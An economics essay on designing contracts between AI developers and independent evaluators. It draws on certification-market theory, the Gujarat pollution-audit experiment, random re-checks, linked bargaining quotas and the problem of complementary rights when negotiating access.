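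A certifier that never lies may still not want to be known as the most accurate. Bouvard and Levy (2013) find in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* that a monopolist certifier's profit first rises and then falls as its reputation for accuracy grows. Accuracy attracts high-quality sellers but sometimes keeps low-quality sellers away, so the certifier may deliberately provide less information. An evaluator that depends on developers' invitations has a similar reason to provide less information, and the developers that would avoid a strict evaluator may be the ones that most need one.

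Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that less precise disclosure reduces the threat of capture. A developer has little reason to corrupt a vague report because the report could not help it much, but such a report is also of little help to readers.

### Whether the seller or the buyer should pay

Stahl and Strausz conclude that the seller should pay for a review, rather than the people who rely on it. In their model, a good is either high or low quality, and only the seller knows which. A high-quality good costs more to produce than an average good is worth, so without certification no high-quality goods reach the market.

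If sellers pay for certification, those with high-quality goods buy it and the others do not. Buyers can then tell the two apart, because a missing certificate is a sign of low quality. If buyers pay, low-quality sellers sometimes charge the price of a high-quality good and hope that nobody checks. Buyers check only some of the time, so they sometimes remain uninformed. The certifier makes this worse by setting its price to keep buyers unsure, because that is when they most want its services. Buyer-paid certification can still be better for society if a subsidy brings its price below cost. An evaluator that works for the public with donors' money is roughly in this position.

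Stahl and Strausz assume that the certifier reports truthfully and deliberately set capture aside, so their result supports developer-paid evaluation only if something else keeps evaluators honest. Credit ratings give some reason to doubt that evaluators stay honest when the party they evaluate pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

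An evaluator still depends on the developer for material even if someone else pays. Stiftung Warentest, a state-subsidised German organisation that tests consumer products, used to order its samples from the producers. Stahl and Strausz report that it started buying them from shops after it noticed that a producer had manipulated samples. An evaluator can similarly test a public model through an ordinary customer account, but it needs the developer to provide access to an unreleased checkpoint or an internal monitoring system.

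### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that payment affects truthfulness comes from a two-year field experiment by Duflo and colleagues in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by a firm that they hire and pay. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Plants in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

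The sample consisted of all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
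4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To measure how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also back-checked some of the remaining plants, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants complied with the limit on airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

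The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain it. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings lay just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

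About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues note that the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

Every treated plant got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues have non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could undo the effect of a generous flat fee by paying the auditor on the side. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks. And an auditor assigned at random would still cut corners if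 the fee did not cover the work.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

A flat fee from a central pool would be the easiest part to copy, provided somebody funds the pool and sets the fee high enough to cover a thorough review.

Random assignment would be harder because the few embedded AI evaluators specialise in different risks, whereas the 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year took the same standard measurements. But even a lottery among three approved evaluators would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one, as long as the developer could not keep strict evaluators off the list.

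The effect on pollution is the least likely to carry over to AI evaluation. The law required plants to submit an audit, and the regulator had cut off utilities to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. An AI developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can usually refuse the review, and an honest report may have no consequences beyond bad publicity.

The biggest obstacle is that AI evaluation mostly lacks standard measurements that a second evaluator could repeat. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, using the same standardised methods, so a large gap between the two readings cast doubt on the auditor. No comparable instrument measures whether a model tends to deceive people. Two competent evaluators can disagree because they wrote different prompts, spent different amounts of time drawing out the model's abilities or interpreted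 the same transcript differently. Paying them to agree might only teach each to give the answer it expects from the other.

A second team can still re-check parts of an evaluation by confirming that the evaluator ran the tests it listed, repeating an attack, or scoring a sample of the same transcripts.

Another approach is to test the evaluator with planted flaws. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that proposes contracts in which the client randomly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it. For example, a trusted third party could hide five weaknesses in a copy of a developer's monitoring system. If the thorough evaluator from the earlier example has an independent 80% chance of finding each weakness and the shallow one has a 20% chance, their chances of finding at least three are 94% and 6%. However, the weaknesses would have to resemble real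 ones, and planting them would probably require help from the developer, which could tip off an evaluator it liked.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a re-check for failures that people can recognise and count. The auditor secretly selects a random sample of a system's real tasks in advance and uses cryptography to prove later that it did not change the selection. The system cannot behave better for the audit because it cannot tell which tasks are in the sample. The same sample also scores the evaluator. If the evaluator claimed a failure rate of *r* and the true rate is *p*, its expected penalty per task is

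*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²,

which is lowest when the evaluator reports the true rate. The incentive is weak for rare failures. With a true rate of 2%, an honest evaluator expects a penalty of 0.0196, and one that claims 0.5% expects 0.0198, so only a very large sample would reliably separate them. deVadoss tested the idea on synthetic data only. It also needs an independent judge of each outcome, and it cannot score a warning about a danger that has not yet occurred.

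### A cheap check first and a costly one second

Where a re-check is possible, it may cost nearly as much as the original review. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) and *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) study contracts that use a costly check only when a cheap one suggests it is worthwhile. The client in these papers is a customer who cannot see whether an AI provider has substituted a cheaper model. The contract sets in advance which results of the cheap check lead to the costly one and what the provider is paid in each case.

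Saig and colleagues calculated such a contract from data on how well three OpenAI models, all since superseded, answered questions. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the costly one was a human comparison with another model's answer. In the best contract, the customer pays $0.03 for each long answer without further checks, sends short answers for comparison, and pays $0.47 for each one that wins. The provider then does best by using the most expensive of the three models. The customer gains $1.00 per question on average, 14% more than under the best contract in which checking does not depend on the first result.

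For an evaluation, the cheap check might be whether the logs show the promised number of test runs, and the costly check might be having a second team repeat some of those runs. Applying the idea to evaluations is an inference, and it works only if the result of the cheap check is at least somewhat correlated with effort.

The check can also cost as much as the client would gain from careful work. In an example from both papers, scaled here to an evaluation, careful work costs the evaluator $100,000 and is worth $200,000 to the client. Only a check costing another $100,000 can reveal whether the evaluator was careful. The client has to pay for both the work and the check, so it gains nothing.

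The client could save money by checking one review in four at random and paying $400,000 only when the check confirms careful work. The evaluator still expects $100,000, the average cost of checking falls to $25,000, and the client gains $75,000. Rarer checks with larger payments would save even more, but Saig and colleagues consider such contracts impractical because the payments eventually exceed any budget and even slightly cautious providers would refuse the gamble.

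A more realistic contract would pay a normal fee and withhold it if the evaluator fails a check. If one review in four is checked, carelessness costs the evaluator only a quarter of its fee on average, so the fee must be $400,000 for every review, twice what the work is worth. Saig and colleagues find that random checks can save money in some contracts of this type, but the checks do not save money in this example. Gujarat combined a 20% chance of a back-check with much smaller differences in pay, perhaps because auditors also feared losing future work. An evaluator's fear of losing its standing could likewise make up for modest penalties.

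The client's right to leave early can also weaken a contract. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, show that a bonus for an unbroken run of successes gives a provider no reason to do good work if the customer leaves after the first failure, because the bonus never comes due. An evaluator paid only on completion runs a related risk if the developer can end the review at any time, and so would have a reason to save unwelcome findings for last. Weekly payment would reduce that risk.

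### Flat fees, developers' money and refusing payment

A flat fee removes the direct reward for a favourable verdict, as does OpenAI's promise that its evaluators' payment never depends on results. But a careless evaluator on a flat fee earns as much as a careful one. The Gujarat results do not show that a flat fee is enough by itself, because the plants there also lost the power to choose their auditors, and others repeated some of the auditors' work.

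The case for letting developers pay is mainly practical. Thorough reviews are expensive, developers have the money, and the budget can grow with the number of models that need testing. It is also reasonable for a company to pay to examine the risks it creates. An evaluator may be tempted to soften a report to win the next contract. A developer could reduce that temptation by committing in advance to several reviews at a fixed price, since it could not then punish a harsh first report by cancelling the second review.

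Refusing payment, as Transluce does, makes an evaluator easier to believe, which is valuable when readers cannot observe its effort. But Transluce still needs OpenAI's cooperation for the broader assessment planned for early 2027, so refusing the fee removes only part of the pressure. Donors who pay instead may have their own views about what a review should find, and a small budget may force an evaluator to do less. The underpriced audits in Gujarat are a warning about small budgets, although the staff of a safety nonprofit probably care more about the result than those auditors did.

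The best payment arrangement probably depends on how easily others can repeat the work. Payment by the developer does the least harm for standard tests that a second team can rerun, because others are then likely to discover carelessness or bias. When nobody can re-check a judgement, such as whether a developer's safety argument is convincing, readers can rely on little except the evaluator's independence, so funding from donors or a common pool is worth the extra trouble.

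## Putting many rights or many models into one contract

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers a single package of access, negotiated once. But evaluation contracts contain several rights, and a developer that keeps releasing models can deal with the same evaluator many times. Trading many items together can remove most of the loss that private information causes, if the items' values are largely unrelated. The economists cited below do not discuss access to AI models, so applying their results to access is an inference. This application assumes private values and that no right affects the worth of another.

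### One price for everything

Suppose a contract covers *n* items whose values to the evaluator are independent of one another. High and low values tend to cancel out, so if each value has a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard deviation of only σ/√*n*. The evaluator still knows things about each item that the developer does not, but the developer can predict the average closely, so the evaluator has little room to misstate it. The same applies to the developer's costs if they are also independent across items.

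Whether a bundle helps depends on whether the average item is worth trading. Suppose each item's value *v* is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, and its cost *c* anywhere from 0 to 1, so the average item is worth 1 and costs 0.5. If the bundle is large and priced at 0.75 per item, both sides almost certainly accept, and together they gain 0.5 per item. Efficient trade would leave out the one item in eight that costs more than it is worth, which would raise the gain to 0.521. The bundle loses only 4% of the possible gain.

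In the earlier example, *v* and *c* can each be anything from 0 to 1. The average item is worth exactly what it costs, so a large bundle creates almost no net value. The parties would gain from trading about half of the items, but an all-or-nothing contract forces them to also trade the items that cost more than they are worth.

| Gain per item | *v* from 0.5 to 1.5, *c* from 0 to 1 | *v* and *c* both from 0 to 1 |
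|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade | 0.521 | 0.167 |
| Best separate contracts without a subsidy | 0.473 | 0.141 |
| Bundle of 4 items | 0.483 | at most 0.082 |
| Bundle of 100 items | 0.500 | at most 0.016 |

In the first case, a bundle of as few as four items does better than separate contracts, while in the second, a bundle of only two does worse.

In access contracts, this is a reason to bundle the rights whose value usually exceeds the burden of granting them, such as checkpoints, test results and ordinary documents, and to negotiate separately over those where this is doubtful. Anthropic's agreement with METR has roughly this form, giving broad access to internal systems but excluding a few categories, such as model architecture.

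A bundle can be efficient and still give one side most of the gain. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2004) cites an earlier finding that a monopolist can sometimes capture almost all the gain by bundling many goods. In the first case, a developer free to set the price could ask for nearly 1 per item, and the evaluator would gain very little.

### Limiting how often a party can exaggerate

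An all-or-nothing bundle makes no use of what the parties know about individual items. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) prove that a contract can use this knowledge if it limits how often each party may make a given claim, a method they call linking decisions.

Their bargaining example, with the amounts scaled to an access deal, starts with a single item. Providing it costs the developer either nothing or $80,000, and the evaluator values it at either $20,000 or $100,000. All four combinations are equally likely, and in three of them the deal is worthwhile. Suppose the parties report their figures and trade at the midpoint whenever the reported value exceeds the reported cost. Suppose also that the evaluator is honest. A developer with no costs then receives $50,000 or $10,000 if it tells the truth, an average of $30,000. If it claims a cost of $80,000, it loses half the deals but receives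 $90,000 in the others, an average of $45,000, so it exaggerates. No voluntary contract without a subsidy can ensure that every worthwhile deal happens.

With ten such items, a linked contract works as follows:

1. The contract sets a quota based on how often each figure normally occurs, here half the time.
2. The developer labels exactly five items "cheap" and five "costly". The evaluator labels exactly five "valuable" and five "less valuable".
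3. The contract treats the labels as true and applies the midpoint rule to each item.
4. Each party accepts or rejects the results as a whole.

The developer can no longer label everything costly. If it uses that label on a cheap item, it has one fewer for an item that really is costly. With one item of each kind and honest labels, the developer expects to gain $30,000 on the cheap item and $5,000 on the costly one, or $35,000 in total. If it swaps the labels, it gains $45,000 on the cheap item, but it always sells the costly one, at an average price of $30,000, and loses $50,000 on it, for a total loss of $5,000.

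The quota forces a developer to mislabel some items if it has, say, seven costly items instead of five. On average, each party has to mislabel 1.2 of ten items (12%), or about 4% of 100 items. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of linked decisions. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a more refined mechanism for bargaining problems, with a loss that shrinks exponentially. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects the original definition of near-honesty by loosening one bound, but the main conclusion still holds.

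A developer must accept or reject the results as a whole. A developer with at least eight costly items out of ten (about 5% of cases) would expect to lose by taking part, so a voluntary contract has to let it leave. But if a developer could withdraw individual items, it would label its costly items cheap and its cheap items costly, then withdraw the ones that are actually costly. It would sell the cheap items for $45,000 on average instead of $30,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein call this "skimming". OpenAI's right to refuse individual requests from Transluce would cause the same problem in a linked contract, unless the contract also limited the number of refusals.

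### Package offers

The linking mechanism requires someone to set the quotas. *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing, 2016) finds that ordinary offers and counteroffers can do as well if the parties know how much they could gain in total and may make offers on packages.

Suppose four items have the same possible costs and values as before, and each of the four combinations occurs exactly once. The parties know that the total gain is $140,000, but neither knows which items to trade. The developer states its cost for each item and offers any package at the sum of those costs plus $70,000. The evaluator keeps the remaining gain, so it does best by choosing the package with the largest total gain. It picks the three worthwhile items and pays $150,000 for rights it values at $220,000, so each party gains $70,000. If the developer overstated a cost, the evaluator might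 drop a worthwhile item, leaving less gain to share.

Negotiating item by item removes this incentive. Suppose two items cost the developer nothing to provide, and the evaluator values one at $100,000 and the other at $20,000. The evaluator would buy both together for $60,000, but if the developer asks $30,000 for each separately, the evaluator buys only the first. Because the developer doesn't know which item the evaluator wants more, it is tempted to charge a high price for both and later lower the price of whichever doesn't sell, which delays a worthwhile trade.

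Package offers can be simple. An offer covering 20 rights can be specified with 21 numbers, a cost for each right and one demanded gain, whereas pricing every combination of those rights would take more than a million prices.

The harder requirement is that the parties know the total gain. Even slight uncertainty about it can bring back inefficient outcomes, because a party may infer far too much from an unexpected offer. For one form of negotiation, Jackson and colleagues restore near-efficient outcomes by assuming that everyone occasionally makes small random mistakes. A later paper, *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2025), extends the theory and adds laboratory experiments, including some in which the parties do not know the total gain.

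Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, tested the same idea at a laboratory in Valencia. Pairs of participants bargained by computer over three items, about half of which were worth trading. The researchers varied what the pairs knew and whether they could make offers on packages. The largest differences were in items with small gains, the ones that private information is most likely to block:

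| What the bargainers knew | Offers allowed | Share of small-gain items traded |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own figures | Either kind | 57% |
| Their own figures and the total gain | Item by item | 54% |
| Their own figures and the total gain | Packages | 72% |
| Everything | Either kind | 81% |

Package offers made no significant difference when the pairs did not know the total, which is the more common situation in access negotiations. Pairs that knew everything traded fewer of the items with large gains (79%) than pairs that knew only their own figures (91%). Some negotiations broke down because better-informed participants held out for a larger share or disagreed about what was fair.

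Bochet and colleagues advise against settling the easy issues first, because negotiating them together with the difficult ones can help the parties agree on both. OpenAI and METR agreed on a study of one training run before they settled the scope of a second, broader assessment. METR may have had good reasons to start early, but it can no longer offer its agreement to the first study in exchange for better terms on the second.

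When a contract has few terms and the total is uncertain, private information still reduces what the parties gain. In *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992) find that the best contracts that keep both sides honest generally require some outcomes that both would rather change afterwards. As with the double auction, such a contract works only if the parties do not expect to renegotiate.

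### Sharing access over time without payments

Linking can also work without money, which matters because evaluators do not appear to pay developers for access. In an example from Jackson and Sonnenschein, two people each value an object at 1 or 10, with equal probability, and each privately knows their own value. If nobody can pay, the best rule under which both report honestly is a coin flip, which produces an average value of 5.5. Always giving the object to the person who values it more would produce 7.75. Linking two objects, so that each person must receive one, raises the average to 7.19 per object. Linking four, with two for each person, raises it to 7.50.

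In practice, organisations often use an artificial currency. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) mentions its use in distributing food-bank donations and university courses. An evaluator could similarly receive 100 points a year and spend more of them on the models or documents it most wanted to see.

Quotas and points work best when the organiser knows how often people have strong needs. Dai and colleagues use audits in place of this knowledge. In their model, an organiser gives one resource per round to one of several participants, who report how much they value it. The organiser can pay to check the winner's true value afterwards. It cannot take the resource back or impose a fine, but it can treat a dishonest winner less favourably in later rounds.

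Checking every winner with the same fixed probability can reduce the loss, but it takes many checks. Dai and colleagues do much better by varying the probability according to what the organiser has learned, and by letting participants object to estimates they believe are biased. The total loss then stays below a limit that does not grow with the number of rounds. The number of checks grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so going from 100 rounds to 1,000 adds about as many checks as going from 10 to 100. The loss limit grows with the square of the number of participants, and the number of checks grows with the cube, so the method suits small groups.

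Evaluation access fits this model if the "resource" is the final say over a release. The evaluator wants a deep review, which the developer wants to avoid. If the developer wins the final say by claiming that its AI model contains unusually sensitive secrets, an independent expert could later check that claim. A developer caught exaggerating would find it harder to win the next time.

The fit is imperfect because the organiser in the model controls the resource, whereas a developer controls its own models and would first have to give up some of that control. It is also easier for an expert to judge whether a secret is real than how much it is worth, although Dai and colleagues extend their results to imperfect audits. Their results describe what happens over many rounds, so they give little guidance for a contract covering five or six releases.

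### What a multi-release agreement could link

The rights in a single contract are poor candidates for averaging, because there are few of them and their costs tend to rise and fall together. A developer that fears leaks will dislike staff interviews, access to documents and detailed publication alike. If every pair of items has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

σ√[(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*].

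For ten unrelated rights, the standard deviation of the average is 32% of the standard deviation for one right. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 74%, and adding more rights can never bring it below 71%, so bundling still leaves most of the private information in place.

Successive releases vary more. One model may depend on a new training method while the next is a modest update, and staff may be overworked before one launch but not before another. The evaluator's interest also varies with what each new model can do.

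Suppose a framework agreement covers eight releases, and for each one the evaluator gets either a deep review or only tests through an API. A deep review costs the developer $400,000 more than API tests if the model is sensitive and $100,000 more if it is ordinary. It is worth $400,000 more to the evaluator if the model is a priority and $100,000 more otherwise. All combinations are equally likely, and each release is independent of the others. The developer must mark exactly four releases as sensitive, and the evaluator must mark exactly four as priorities. A release gets a deep review if only the evaluator marks it, and only API tests if only the developer does. If both or neither mark it, a coin toss decides.

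When the developer marks a model, the chance of a deep review falls by 50 percentage points, whatever the evaluator does. A mark saves the developer an average of $50,000 on an ordinary model and $200,000 on a sensitive one, so using it on an ordinary model instead of a sensitive one costs the developer $150,000 on average.

Because the quotas force each side to mislabel about one release in eight, the agreement creates an average gain of about $54,000 per release instead of the possible $75,000. Choosing the reviews at random would create no gain on average. If the evaluator paid the developer a flat $125,000 per release, both sides would be better off on average, and the payment would not affect their marks. If the evaluator cannot pay, the developer must get a similar benefit another way, perhaps through public credibility or the flaws the evaluator finds.

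#### When the releases are too similar

Correlation weakens this result because a party can reveal which releases matter most to it only if some matter more than others. If all eight models are sensitive, the developer has to choose four more or less arbitrarily. If each side has an even chance that its eight releases are all alike, the average gain falls from $54,000 to $27,000. A developer whose models are all sensitive would also expect costs of $200,000 per release, more than the $125,000 payment, and would refuse to sign.

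A real developer's fear of leaks probably changes little from one model to the next, since the same engineers reuse many of the same methods. A framework agreement could set protections for those methods once and use the quota for things that vary, such as timing, staff availability and features unique to one model.

Redactions may be easier to link than releases, because a report can contain dozens of separate passages. If a developer could redact only a limited number of passages for commercial reasons, it would have to save its redactions for its most valuable secrets. Passages that could help an attacker should not count towards the limit, because otherwise a developer that had reached it would have to publish them.

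#### Setting and enforcing the quota

Nobody knows how many of a developer's next eight models will be sensitive. If the contract allows four marks and six models turn out to be sensitive, the developer must leave at least two of those six unmarked. Jackson and Sonnenschein note that the loss grows gradually as the quota becomes less accurate, so a rough estimate can still be useful. For some problems, the parties can rank the items instead of estimating. That could work for a list of documents, but a developer cannot rank models it has not built.

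Each party can follow a simple strategy over time, labelling each release honestly until it runs out of one label. This works well only if there are many releases and both sides care about later ones nearly as much as the current one. Executives under pressure to launch may use their labels too early, or save them for too long if they expect each new model to contain more valuable secrets than the last.

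There are few evaluators, but a quota could still cover a developer's dealings with all of them. Jackson and Sonnenschein point out that a seller's claims can be linked across many buyers, even if each buyer wants only one item. OpenAI could, for example, have a single allowance of secrecy claims for its work with Apollo, METR and Transluce. Someone would need to count the claims, and the evaluators' confidentiality terms would have to allow the count.

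A developer that could leave the contract after using its last mark would benefit from the quota without being held to its limit. The contract would therefore have to make leaving difficult, for instance by requiring a long notice period that covers the next release. The public accounts of the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements do not describe such a quota.

Hidden flaws also violate the assumption of private values. A developer that knows a model is unsafe has a strong reason to mark it as sensitive, and the quota would then protect the model that most needs review. The contract could limit this by requiring a basic safety test for every release, marked or not, and using marks only to decide how much more the evaluator may examine.

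## Access combined with the fixing of problems: when complementary rights help

The right to evaluate a model and the right to have its flaws fixed are complementary, meaning they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. A report on a flaw is more useful if the developer then repairs it, and the developer can hardly repair a flaw that nobody has found. The averaging argument for bundles does not cover complementary rights because it requires that no right affects the value of another. Combining access with repair could still help by making the whole deal more valuable. Whether it does depends mainly on how certain the extra value is and how much the developer has to promise to fix.

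### Two rights that act as one good

In the extreme case, access is worthless to the evaluator unless the developer fixes the problems the evaluator finds, and a promise of fixes is worthless without access. The parties are then in effect trading a single indivisible good, the pair of rights. Let *v* be the pair's value to the evaluator and *c* the developer's cost of granting it. If the ranges of possible values of *v* and *c* overlap, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies as it did to access alone.

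*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) proves this for less extreme complements too. In its model, two parties negotiate over two assets, and each privately knows what it would pay for the first, for the second and for both. If one party owns both assets and the assets are complements for both parties, efficient trade is impossible whatever the probabilities. For a developer, complementarity means that granting both rights costs less than the combined cost of granting each on its own. This is plausible because a published flaw does less damage once the developer has repaired it. The proof assumes that the buyer might value the assets at nothing, so it does not cover a pair that is certain to be worth trading.

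A single contract for both rights is still better than two. Suppose the pair is worth $300,000 to the evaluator and each right costs the developer $100,000. If the evaluator first pays $150,000 for access, it cannot get that money back, and the developer can ask for nearly $300,000 for the repairs. An evaluator that foresees this will not buy access. Negotiating both rights at once avoids this, but it does not solve the problem of private information.

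### How certain the added value has to be

In the earlier example, *v* and *c* can each be any amount from 0 to 1, all equally likely. Suppose a right to repairs raises the evaluator's value by an amount *d* that both sides know, so that *v* now lies between *d* and 1 + *d*. If the repairs also cost the developer a known amount, *d* is the increase in value minus that cost.

On average, *v* now exceeds *c* by *d*. An efficient contract also avoids the deals in which *c* is greater than *v*, which saves a further (1 − *d*)³/6 on average. The expected gain is therefore

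*d* + (1 − *d*)³/6.

As before, the subsidy has to match this gain, less whatever entry fees the worst-off types would pay. Those fees were zero without the added value, but now both types expect to gain something. A developer with a cost of 1 gains whenever *v* is above 1, which is worth *d*²/2 to it on average, and an evaluator with the lowest value, *d*, also expects *d*²/2. The two fees together bring in *d*², so the subsidy that efficiency requires is

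*d* + (1 − *d*)³/6 − *d*².

The parties could instead use a fixed price, which needs no subsidy. The best fixed price is (1 + *d*)/2, halfway between the lowest cost and the highest value, and it yields an expected gain of (1 + *d*)³/8.

| Added value *d* | Efficient gain | Subsidy needed for efficiency | Share of the gain a fixed price captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0.320 | 0.258 | 76% |
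| 0.5 | 0.521 | 0.271 | 81% |
| 0.75 | 0.753 | 0.190 | 89% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 100% |

A moderate complement makes full efficiency more expensive. At $400,000 per unit, the subsidy rises from about $67,000 without the right to repairs to about $108,000 when *d* is 0.5, because the gain grows roughly in proportion to *d*, while the fees grow with its square and so bring in little when *d* is small. The subsidy peaks when *d* is about 0.41 and stays above its original level until *d* reaches about 0.79.

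Adding repairs can be a good idea even though it raises the subsidy needed for every worthwhile deal to go through, including deals with very small gains. Without a subsidy, the parties can still do better than before. When *d* is 0.5, a fixed price captures more of the gain, and the best contract without a subsidy captures 91% of it instead of 84%.

The problem disappears only when *d* reaches 1, because a price of 1 then suits every evaluator and every developer.

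#### When the added value is private too

The calculation assumes that both sides know *d*. But a skilled evaluator finds more flaws, so a promise to repair them is worth more to it, and only the evaluator knows how skilled it is. Suppose the promise multiplies the value of access by *m*, whatever that value is. *v* then ranges from 0 to *m*, and efficiency requires a subsidy of

∫₀¹ *t*(1 − *t*/*m*) d*t* = 1/2 − 1/(3*m*).

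If the promise doubles the value of access, the subsidy rises from 1/6 to 1/3. Raising *m* further never lowers the subsidy, because some evaluators would still value access and the promise together at less than they might cost. But the lost gains become small as *m* grows. A fixed price of 1 captures 86% of the efficient gain when *m* is 2 and more than 99% when *m* is 10.

A developer's private knowledge of repair costs has a similar effect. If a repair could take an afternoon or require a new training run, and only the developer can estimate which, promising the repair in advance widens the range of *c*. The bundle is a safe deal only if its extra value to the evaluator exceeds this added uncertainty.

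### Which kinds of goods escape the theorem

In *Two-sided allocation problems, decomposability, and the impossibility of efficient trade*, Delacretaz, Loertscher and colleagues (2019) show that the impossibility result extends to many markets with different goods, several buyers and sellers, and private information about each good. It holds when each party can be treated as a set of units that each trade a single item.

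An evaluator that values one document at $50,000 and a second, similar one at $30,000 behaves like two imaginary evaluators, one willing to pay $50,000 for a document and the other $30,000. Splitting every buyer and seller this way gives a market in which each imaginary party trades with at most one other. In 1962 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley showed that buyers and sellers in such a market are complements, since an additional seller increases what a buyer adds to the total gain, and vice versa. An efficient contract that keeps everyone honest has to leave each party with roughly what its presence adds to that gain. When buyers and sellers are complements, these contributions add up to more than the total gain, so the contract runs a deficit.

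The payoffs that pass this test are those in which each extra item or partner counts for less. Delacrétaz, Kominers and Nichifor (2020), in *Comparative Statics for Size-Dependent Discounts in Matching Markets*, study such preferences, in which an agent discounts each additional partner. A closely related paper, *Two-sided matching, private information, and the impossibility of ex post efficient trade*, lists settings where the impossibility holds, including all markets where each buyer deals with one seller and markets in identical goods where each further unit is worth less. The result assumes that the least efficient types never trade. This assumption matters in the table too, where the subsidy vanishes once even the developer with the highest costs is sure of a deal.

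Complementary rights fail the test. Suppose one document is worth $30,000 alone and the second adds $70,000, because each makes the other easier to understand. The first imaginary evaluator would pay up to $30,000 and the second up to $70,000. If only one document were available, the market would assign it to the second evaluator and value it at $70,000, although one document alone is worth only $30,000. The theorem by Delacretaz and colleagues therefore does not apply.

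That does not make efficient trade possible. With one developer and one evaluator, the whole gain is lost if either leaves, so a contract that gets both to report honestly has to credit each with the whole gain. Unless even the worst-off types expect to gain, the contract runs a deficit equal to the whole gain, whether or not the rights are complementary.

#### When each side already owns something

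Figueroa and Skreta find an exception when each party initially owns one of two complementary assets. Efficient trade is then possible for some probabilities. It requires that, often enough, one party values the pair at more than the highest total the two could want for the assets they already hold. That party can then pay even the highest price the other might demand.

Most access deals do not have this form, because the developer controls both its systems and the repairs to them. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire comes closest, since OpenAI's training runs and Goodfire's tools are each of limited use without the other. An evaluator that contributes only its staff's time is an ordinary buyer of access. Owning a method that the developer needs for its repairs may improve an evaluator's chances of a deal, but it also gives the evaluator the same commercial interest in the developer's business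 that makes Goodfire's independence doubtful.

### When several owners must consent

Some reviews need permission from others besides the developer. Customers may have a say over logs that contain their data, and an investigation of a break-in may need records from both the company whose agents broke in and the company they attacked. If the review is worthless unless they all agree, each can demand a large share of the gain. This is the hold-out problem, which property developers also face when they need every plot on a site.

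Kominers and Weyl, in *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements*, trace the problem to the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 work. Suppose access costs its owners nothing and the evaluator's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A single owner earns most by charging 1/2, and the evaluator buys half the time. If the evaluator instead needs rights from two owners who set their prices separately, each charges 1/3. The total price is then 2/3, so the evaluator buys only a third of the time, and the two owners together earn less than the single owner did. With ten owners, the evaluator buys one time in eleven.

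The evaluator could instead set the prices itself and pay only if every owner accepts. Owners then have no reason to exaggerate how much they value their rights, but some may still refuse because the price really is too low for them. Kominers and Weyl calculate that if each of 100 owners has a 95% chance of accepting, the chance that all of them accept is below 1%.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a decision that requires unanimous agreement, where each party privately and independently knows what it would gain or lose. Under mild conditions, the probability of reaching an efficient agreement falls towards zero as the number of parties grows, whatever procedure they use. In one of the paper's examples, this happens even though everyone knows that agreement would be efficient.

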